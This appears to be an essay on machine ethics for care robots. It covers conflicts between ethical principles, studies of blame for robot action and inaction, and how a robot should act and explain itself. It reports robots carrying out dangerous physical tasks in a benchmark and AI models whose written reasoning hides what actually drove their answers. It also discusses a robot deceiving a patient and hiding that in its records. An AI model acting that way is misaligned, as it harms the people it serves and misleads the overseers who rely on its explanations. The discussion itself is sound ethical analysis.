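The adversary results are some evidence that written rules influence a model's judgements, though a robot could still state a Kantian principle and act on something else. The same model with its values reversed did much better with a detailed constitution than with "You Decide". The results also suggest that vague rules have less influence. Sermanet and colleagues found that short, general constitutions relied heavily on the underlying model's sense of good and bad. "Be a utilitarian" is also short and general, so it would leave the model to decide what counts as well-being and how bad a false belief is.

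Judging an instruction correctly is still different from refusing to carry it out. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* describes RoboHarm, a benchmark that gave real robot arms five dangerous tasks, 20 times each:

| Model | Refused | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 |

All of Claude's refusals were for stabbing a baby doll. It never refused to heat a can of compressed air or to mix bleach with ammonia, although a chatbot would normally warn against both. So a model that would warn about a danger in chat may still carry out the dangerous task when it controls an arm. MolmoAct2 completed the fewest tasks, but this wasn't caution, because it has no way to refuse in words. The test used only one wording per task and didn't give the robots an ethical theory to follow,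 so it can't show whether a written principle would have changed the results.

A model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it made a decision either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. If moral decisions work similarly, Mr. Smith's robot could lie because its prompt stressed exercise targets, then give a utilitarian justification that had no part in the decision.

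Yaacov's design would build in a gap of this kind, because the fast model would act and the slower model would reconstruct the reasons afterwards, if someone asked. Those reasons might be a good argument for the action without having caused it. HERA has no such gap, because IMMANUEL cites the condition that failed in the calculation.

A builder can check for the problem by changing the theory while keeping everything else the same. Rao and colleagues did this with written dilemmas, and a builder could do it with a care robot in a simulated home. The robot would meet the same unmotivated patient many times, sometimes with a utilitarian policy and sometimes with double effect. If it told the junkyard story equally often under both policies, the theory would be affecting only its explanations. The builder should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the patient's name or the order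 of the instructions. If these details changed the robot's behaviour as much as the theory did, Mr. Smith's choice of theory would matter little.

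## What should a robot do when its principles give opposite orders?

A robot faces a principle conflict when it has no option that all its principles permit. Mr. Smith's robot faces one because utilitarianism forbids keeping quiet, the principle of double effect forbids telling the junkyard story, and HERA's model includes no other options.

Principles can disagree without conflicting. The utilitarian principle forbids keeping quiet and the Pareto principle permits it, but both permit the lie, so a robot with just these two could follow both by lying. Strictly speaking, one principle is enough for a conflict, since the Asimovian principle alone forbids every plan in the trolley case.

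A conflict between theories is different from a clash of duties within one theory. When fidelity and beneficence clash, Ross's theory still gives one verdict, in favour of the weightier duty, even if the weighing is hard. Utilitarianism and double effect share no procedure for resolving a conflict between them.

The two principles disagree even though HERA's model contains no factual doubt. Better information could settle whether Mr. Smith would believe the story, but it wouldn't remove the conflict. Disagreement among users is a separate problem, because it can arise even when they share a principle. Mr. Smith's daughter might want the robot to lie while he wants the truth, and both could be utilitarians who differ about how much the exercise would help. The robot would then have to decide whom to obey.

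### From two "oughts" to a contradiction

Suppose the robot treats both verdicts as plain facts about what it ought to do. Philosophers have a standard argument that this leads to a contradiction:

1. The robot ought to tell the junkyard story.
2. The robot ought to refrain from telling it.
3. It can't do both.
4. If it ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it ought to do both.
5. If it ought to do something, it can do it.
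6. So it ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 4), and therefore it can (from 5), which contradicts 3.

Philosophers call premise 4 agglomeration and premise 5 "ought implies can". If O means "ought" and ◇ means "possible", premise 4 is (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B) and premise 5 is OA → ◇A. The contradiction matters to programmers too, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A robot that reasoned this way could also derive that it ought to lock Mr. Smith out of his kitchen.

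In 1965, Bernard Williams thought that people really do face dilemmas, and he rejected premise 4, agglomeration. Other judgements of this sort don't combine. It may be sensible to buy one flat and sensible to buy another, but not sensible to buy both. But agglomeration looks harmless in ordinary cases. If the robot ought to bring Mr. Smith his pills and ought to bring him water, surely it ought to bring both. Someone who agrees with Williams could say that "oughts" combine only when one can act on all of them together, but a critic will want a reason for this restriction besides its convenience.

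In 1980 Ruth Barcan Marcus defended dilemmas in another way, arguing that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. Her example is a card game where black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, but with luck the players might never turn up such a pair. By this standard, utilitarianism and double effect are consistent with each other, since the robot could satisfy both in a world where Mr. Smith enjoyed exercise. Marcus also treated the link between "ought" and "can" as a goal. She thought people should arrange their lives and institutions so that they can do everything they ought to do, though they won't always succeed.

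Critics such as Earl Conee and Alan Donagan keep premises 4 and 5 and conclude that 1 and 2 can't both be true. At most one of them states what the robot ought to do, all things considered, and the other states a consideration that was outweighed, like one of Ross's overridden duties. This is probably the simplest position for someone who believes in a single correct theory, but it doesn't help a builder who couldn't tell which theory was correct and so installed two.

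Builders can avoid the contradiction more easily by labelling each verdict with the principle it comes from. "Utilitarianism requires the lie" and "double effect forbids the lie" can both be true, just as one country can require cars to drive on the right and another can forbid it. Agglomeration then applies only to verdicts with the same label. HERA already labels its output this way, so the program keeps working when its principles disagree.

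However, a labelled verdict doesn't determine what the robot should do. If the builder adds the rule "do whatever any of your principles requires", the verdicts lose their labels and contradict each other again. The builder needs a rule that turns labelled verdicts into a single action, and the responses to conflict below are all attempts at such a rule.

### Keeping only what every principle permits

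The most cautious rule is to discard any option that at least one principle forbids. Kim and colleagues' tests for action plans use this rule, and it works well when some option remains, but in the lying case none does. Adding another principle, such as Kantianism for the sake of balance, can't help, because it can only remove more options and so makes it more likely that the robot will end up with none.

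An empty list does tell the robot that the case is hard, and it could pass the case to a person.

### Asking a person

Lindner and colleagues want robots to ask humans what they think is right when principles conflict, but don't say which humans. A robot could ask Mr. Smith's nurse, who knows his health, or his daughter, who knows his character. Either might have her own motives, such as wanting fewer visits or phone calls. The person asked will also have moral views, so a care company that sends every question to a utilitarian nurse has more or less chosen utilitarianism.

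Asking takes time as well. If the robot sends its question on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the robot still has to do something on Saturday. It needs a rule for the meantime, and choosing that rule raises the same conflict on a smaller scale.

Mr. Smith has the best claim to decide, but the robot can't ask him about the lie without revealing it. If he gave an answer when the robot was installed, it could act on that. It could also ask him an honest question that doesn't reveal the lie, such as what would get him out of his chair. His answer wouldn't resolve the conflict between the principles, but it might make the lie unnecessary.

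People may also judge a hesitant robot harshly, as they did in Lindner and Stellmach's pilot study. *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot* reports that expressed uncertainty affected blame more than it affected judgements of whether the decision was wrong. A second experiment suggested that people blamed the uncertain robot more because it seemed more humanlike. If that is right, the extra blame is not a reason to hide the robot's doubts from a nurse, who needs to know about them.

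### Doing nothing

A rule that the robot should hold back whenever its principles conflict ranks principles that prohibit actions above principles that demand them, so it is not neutral. In the lying case, the rule favours double effect completely, because double effect requires the robot to hold back and utilitarianism forbids holding back.

Psychologists have studied how people react to robots that choose not to act, mostly with one story. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. A repairman, or in some versions an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill a single miner who is wearing a headset and can't hear it.

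Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, used this story to compare how people judge the repairman and the robot. People blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, even though most thought he was permitted to divert it. They blamed the robot more than the repairman for leaving the train alone. Scheutz and Malle later reported that, overall, 71% of people in the first study found the sacrifice permissible, and 70% on another measure found it not wrong.

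Further studies mostly found the same pattern, but only under some conditions. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, ran three more, the first with 633 participants, and added drawings of the agent at the switch. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for inaction than for action, and a human more for action than for inaction. This difference between robots and humans disappeared when the robot looked humanoid. They also mention that it can disappear if the story's wording draws attention to the victims, as in "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of "switch the train onto the side rail".

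This effect depends on a drawing and a choice of verb, so it is weak support for a design rule, but it does seem to hold across cultures. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, ran a closely matched version with 503 people in Japan, then a second experiment in Japan and the United States. In both countries, people gave more blame to robots that failed to intervene. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found this, but it differed from the American study in several ways.

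Some participants rejected the idea of blaming the robot, because it was "just a robot" or because they thought its designers should be blamed instead. In Komatsu and colleagues' first experiment, 16% of those who read about a robot did so, compared with an average of 32% in three earlier American studies. The blame figures therefore describe only people who accept that a robot can be blamed. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because people can easily imagine themselves in the repairman's place and find excuses for him, which is harder with a robot.

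Experiments don't always find that people judge humans and machines differently. In one reported in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants gave acting an average morality rating of 37.5 and not acting 63.8, with no significant difference between human and AI agents.

### Who programmed the robot?

A robot at a switch does what somebody programmed it to do, and people judge the case differently when they are reminded of this. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults the mine story in four versions:

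| Whose decision participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Results for the repairman and the robot were similar, and the 5.6-point gap in the last column was not statistically significant. Mentioning the engineers lowered support for diverting the train by around 8 to 13 points compared with describing the robot alone. The smallest of these drops, in the share of people who thought it permissible for the engineers to program the diversion, just missed the usual threshold for significance.

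This study measured what people think is permissible, not how much they blame anyone, so it doesn't contradict the earlier work. But it complicates the lesson for builders, because the public may blame a robot for standing by while four miners die and may also object to engineers who decided in advance that it should kill the fifth. Chen and Xie point out that programmers have time to reflect, unlike a repairman in an emergency, so people might expect more of them.

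In their data, 89 of the 333 people who called the diversion impermissible said that it should happen anyway. Some of them may have misread the question, but their answer is also consistent with Williams's view that a person can be right to do something and still do wrong in doing it.

### From the mine to Mr. Smith

People may not want Mr. Smith's robot to act, and therefore to lie, even though the mine studies might suggest that they would. In Wächter and Lindner's small study, the median blame in the mine case was higher for the robot that saved only one miner, but in the lying case it was higher for the robot that lied.

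The two cases also differ in that the single miner's death is a side effect, whereas Mr. Smith's false belief is the means. Scheutz and Malle note that in earlier research people found killing less acceptable when the death was a means, and they wrote a version of the mine story with that structure. According to Chen and Xie, people tend to apply similar norms to humans and robots when the harm is a side effect, but when it is a means, more people think a robot should make the sacrifice than think a human should. Nobody has shown that this also holds for deception.

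Research on care suggests that robots should be reluctant to override a patient's decisions. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a study in which people accepted a decision to medicate a patient by force when a human made it but not when a machine did, although the causes and results were identical. People also accepted it when a nurse, human or robot, disobeyed an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. Tricking Mr. Smith into exercising is milder than forcing medicine on a patient, but it also bypasses his decision.

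People may not want robots to be utilitarian in emergencies. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same. So when people blame a robot for leaving the train alone, they may be objecting to its inaction rather than to its failure to save the most people.

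These results show that a builder can't defend inaction by claiming that nobody will mind, though they don't show which action is right.

### Rules that always give an answer

A robot that has no time to ask, and can't safely do nothing, needs a rule that always gives an answer. The simplest is a fixed priority. A robot that puts double effect first tells Mr. Smith the truth, while one that puts utilitarianism first tells him the false story about the junkyard. A fixed priority is fast, and Mr. Smith can learn in advance what to expect. But the lower-ranked principle always loses, however much is at stake. With double effect first, the robot would let him die of inactivity rather than lie to him once, and with utilitarianism first, it would deceive him just to lower his blood pressure slightly.

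A builder could add a threshold, so that double effect comes first unless his life is in danger. This seems closer to what most people would accept. But much of the robot's moral decision would then depend on the threshold, and neither theory determines where to set it. Strict defenders of double effect would reject the exception.

The robot could instead choose the option that involves the least serious violation. ETHAN, the agent with ranked principles, does this for unmanned aircraft, using a ranking that people supply. Without a ranking, the robot must compare a bad means with a loss of health, and it has no common scale for doing so. Methods for weighing theories have the same problem. Counting violations doesn't help either, because lying and keeping quiet each break one principle.

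Builders could grade violations more coarsely, as minor, serious or grave, separately for each principle. Defenders of double effect might grade the junkyard story as serious, because it frightens a dependent man, while utilitarians might grade a week without exercise as minor. The robot would then be honest this week. After a year without exercise, utilitarians might grade the neglect as grave, and the robot would lie. Grading responds to the stakes better than a fixed priority does, but it still assumes that "serious" means the same thing to both sides, so it still needs the missing common scale, though a coarser one.

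Drawing lots lets a robot choose between principles without comparing them. A lottery is fair when two people in equal danger have the same claim to rescue, because it gives each the same chance. It would suit the pair in Winfield's experiment, whom a robot might fail to save if it hesitates. But utilitarianism and double effect are not people with a claim to equal chances. The person with a claim is Mr. Smith, who would hardly feel fairly treated if the robot deceived him because of a coin toss.

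Repetition makes this worse, as it does when a robot draws a theory at random for every decision. If the robot tosses a coin every morning, it has a 127 in 128 chance of telling the story within a week. To avoid this, the robot would have to draw once and stick to the result, but a builder willing to bind it to a random result might as well bind it to a decision somebody has thought about.

### Looking for another option

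It is odd for a carer to have to choose between frightening Mr. Smith and saying nothing. Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues took up this point in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot* after participants in earlier studies proposed solutions that weren't in the story. One wanted to tell somebody who could warn the miner. They argue that a dilemma is often more a tragedy than a puzzle, a burden that circumstances have put on one person, and that changing the circumstances may be the better response.

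Their robot works with plans, each of which it tests against one ethical principle:

1. If the principle permits one of the plans, the robot chooses it and gives that as the reason.
2. If the principle permits none, a "fatalistic" robot says that it doesn't matter which plan anyone follows.
3. A "creative" robot instead alters the description of the situation until it contains a plan that the principle permits.

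The robot can alter the description by delaying an event, adding a fact, adding an action or changing how bad a consequence is. For Mr. Smith, it adds reminding him how great life is with his grandchildren. In the model, the reminder motivates him just as the lie does, and it has a utility of 0, compared with −1 for the lie.

In Mr. Smith's case, the procedure would not start a search for new options, because it does so only when a single principle forbids every existing option. Each principle permits something here, because deontology permits not lying and the utilitarian and Asimovian principles permit lying. A robot that followed the steps literally would therefore never consider the option involving the grandchildren. A builder using several principles should make the robot search whenever no option satisfies all of them, which is an easy change.

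Letting the robot change how bad a consequence is seems more dangerous. If it may decide that a false belief isn't so bad, it can set that belief's utility to 0, and the junkyard story then passes double effect. A person who reasoned this way would be making excuses. The robot should be able to add honest actions to its list, but it shouldn't be able to edit the values people use to judge its actions.

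To find out what people thought of the creative robot, Lindner and colleagues recruited 200 participants online. Each read one dilemma and watched four videos of IMMANUEL, giving a fatalistic, a utilitarian, a deontological and a creative answer. The third dilemma was about a child who wants to watch a film that a parent has forbidden. These are the numbers who preferred each answer:

| Dilemma | Fatalistic | Utilitarian | Deontological | Creative |
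|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to Mr. Smith (73 people) | 3 | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| Mine train (64 people) | 9 | 12 | 4 | 39 |
| Forbidden film (63 people) | 2 | 11 | 31 | 19 |

In the lying case, 78% preferred the creative answer, which was to remind Mr. Smith of his grandchildren. In the film case, about half thought the robot should simply obey the parent, so people don't choose the creative answer automatically. Lindner and colleagues conclude that creative answers appeal most where people have no clear preference among the original options.

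The 78% result is less impressive than it sounds. The creative answer served Mr. Smith's health without any moral compromise, so it would have been strange to prefer the lie. The participants were also 30 years old on average, and the study didn't survey people of Mr. Smith's age. It does show that people don't regard a third option as cheating, which they might well have done.

### What if the honest option works less well?

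In real life, a reminder about grandchildren may fail, especially if they rarely visit. With HERA's original utilities, the false belief is a tenth as bad as ill health, so a utilitarian prefers the reminder to the lie only if its chance of success is less than 10 percentage points lower. If the lie would work 80% of the time, the reminder would have to work more than 70% of the time to be preferred, and at exactly 70% the two are equal. Below 70%, the utilitarian prefers the lie and the principles conflict again.

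But the robot can try the reminder first and leave the decision about lying for later. The fitness sensor estimates an 80% chance that the story will work and a 20% chance that an honest reminder will. With these estimates, telling the story now has an expected utility of 2. Trying the reminder first, and telling the story only if it fails, gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, minus the utility lost to the delay.

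Even a utilitarian should therefore begin with the reminder, as long as the delay reduces utility by less than 0.6. A defender of double effect also permits the reminder, so the two agree about what the robot should do this morning, even though double effect forbids the lie that the utilitarian has planned for afterwards.

The robot can use that agreement repeatedly. After the grandchildren it could try a shorter walk, a neighbour's company or a visit from a physiotherapist, and each attempt gives the nurse more time to answer. But the robot may run out of honest ideas, or his health may get worse so quickly that further delay would harm him. Then the robot again has no option that all its principles allow. Somebody also has to think of the options, and Lindner and colleagues had to write the creative situations by hand. A language model could suggest more, but the robot would still need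 to check that each suggestion was honest and likely to work.

### Should a robot act where ethicists disagree?

Some researchers would keep the robot out of such cases entirely. Anderson and Anderson, for example, hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This position has some merit. If people who have studied lying for decades can't agree about the junkyard story, a care company shouldn't settle the matter in software for ten thousand homes.

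Tolmeijer and colleagues give three objections to banning machines from disputed cases. Not acting is itself a decision with moral consequences, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia illustrates. A ban would also give up the benefits of using machines; driverless cars, for example, might prevent accidents. And it would do nothing to encourage the discussion that might end the disagreement.

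The first reply is correct that refraining is a choice, so a builder must justify a robot's inaction as well as its actions. But it doesn't follow that refraining is as bad as acting. Many deontologists think that harming someone is worse than allowing harm, and they can accept that the robot chose to keep quiet while denying that it wronged Mr. Smith.

The second reply depends on what the robot has to give up. A care robot that may not tell lies whose morality is disputed can still do nearly all its useful work. A robot at a railway switch has no undisputed option, and if it freezes, four people die. So the Andersons' view works as a limit on particular actions when the robot has a better option. When it doesn't, people need to agree on a rule beforehand or keep the robot out of that situation.

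### Time, reversibility and who bears the harm

The responses differ in how long they take, whether anyone can correct a mistake, and who suffers from it:

| Response | Time it takes | Can someone correct a mistake? | Who bears the harm of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Minutes to days | Usually, if the robot does nothing drastic while it waits | Whoever needs help in the meantime |
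| Do nothing | None | Yes for a missed walk, no for a crash | Whoever needed the robot to act |
| Fixed priority | None | Depends on which principle comes first | Whoever the lower principle would have protected |
| Least serious violation | Little, once people have graded the violations | Depends on the action | Whoever suffers the harm that the graders underrated |
| Draw lots | None | Not if the lie wins | Whoever loses the draw |
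| Look for another option | Seconds to weeks | Usually, if the new option is honest | Whoever suffers from the delay |

Mr. Smith's health will suffer over months, so his robot has time to look for honest options, ask him what he would enjoy, and wait for the nurse. The robot in the mine has seconds, so only a rule that somebody chose in advance will help.

Honesty is also the more reversible choice in Mr. Smith's home. If the robot tells the truth today and that turns out to be a mistake, it can try something else tomorrow. If it tells him the story and later confesses, it can't restore the trust he had before. This is a reason to try honesty before the story, and a utilitarian can accept it. It isn't a reason to prefer inaction in general, because inaction can also be irreversible, as it would be for the four miners.

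Whether the person who bears the harm had a say also matters. Mr. Smith suffers if the robot deceives him and also if he stays ill, so his earlier wishes should carry great weight when the principles conflict. If he said on the first day that he never wanted to hear a lie, a utilitarian nurse shouldn't overrule him. The single miner on the side rail, however, agreed to nothing, and the repair company profits from the robot. So the company shouldn't be able to settle that conflict alone, which is a good reason to use a publicly agreed rule, even one that some ethicists would reject.

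### What the robot owes afterwards

People often feel regret after a moral dilemma, even when they chose the best available option. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help at an accident usually apologizes, though she would do the same again. Philosophers call this moral residue. Williams took such regret as evidence that the overridden obligation doesn't simply disappear. Critics reply that regret proves little, because a lorry driver who accidentally kills a child will also feel terrible, even if he did nothing wrong.

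A robot presumably has no regrets, so the remaining question is what it and the people responsible for it should do. Both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept this, since even someone who thinks that the duty the robot didn't follow had no force can agree that Mr. Smith deserves an explanation.

The robot's explanation should mention the principle it overrode. A robot that kept quiet could tell the nurse that it ruled out one way of motivating Mr. Smith as deceptive, and that his health may be worse as a result. The robot should also say that people set its priorities. Given Chen and Xie's findings, this might make people less willing to accept a robot that sacrifices someone, but hiding the engineers' role to win approval would also be deceptive.

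A record lets people check the robot's explanation. It should contain the options the robot considered, each principle's verdict, whom the robot asked, what they answered and how long that took. If the robot wrote this down before acting, nobody could invent a better reason afterwards. Mr. Smith should be able to see the record, but a robot that was still relying on the junkyard story would have to hide the entry from him. If a care company finds it needs secret entries, that is a warning that he probably wouldn't accept what the robot is doing.

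The records also help the builder and the care company fulfil the duty that Marcus described, to arrange things so that fewer conflicts arise. If the same conflict appears in fifty homes, they can add a walking group or more visits from physiotherapists, which does more good than a cleverer rule for choosing between lying and neglect.

How the robot should make amends depends on which principle it violated. If it lied to get Mr. Smith to exercise, it owes him the truth, but he may stop exercising once he hears it. Waiting until exercise has become a habit would protect his health but prolong the deception, so the person who approved the lie should set a date for the confession before the robot lies to him. If the robot was honest and he stayed in his chair, an apology would be of little use to him, and the care company should send someone to take him for a walk.
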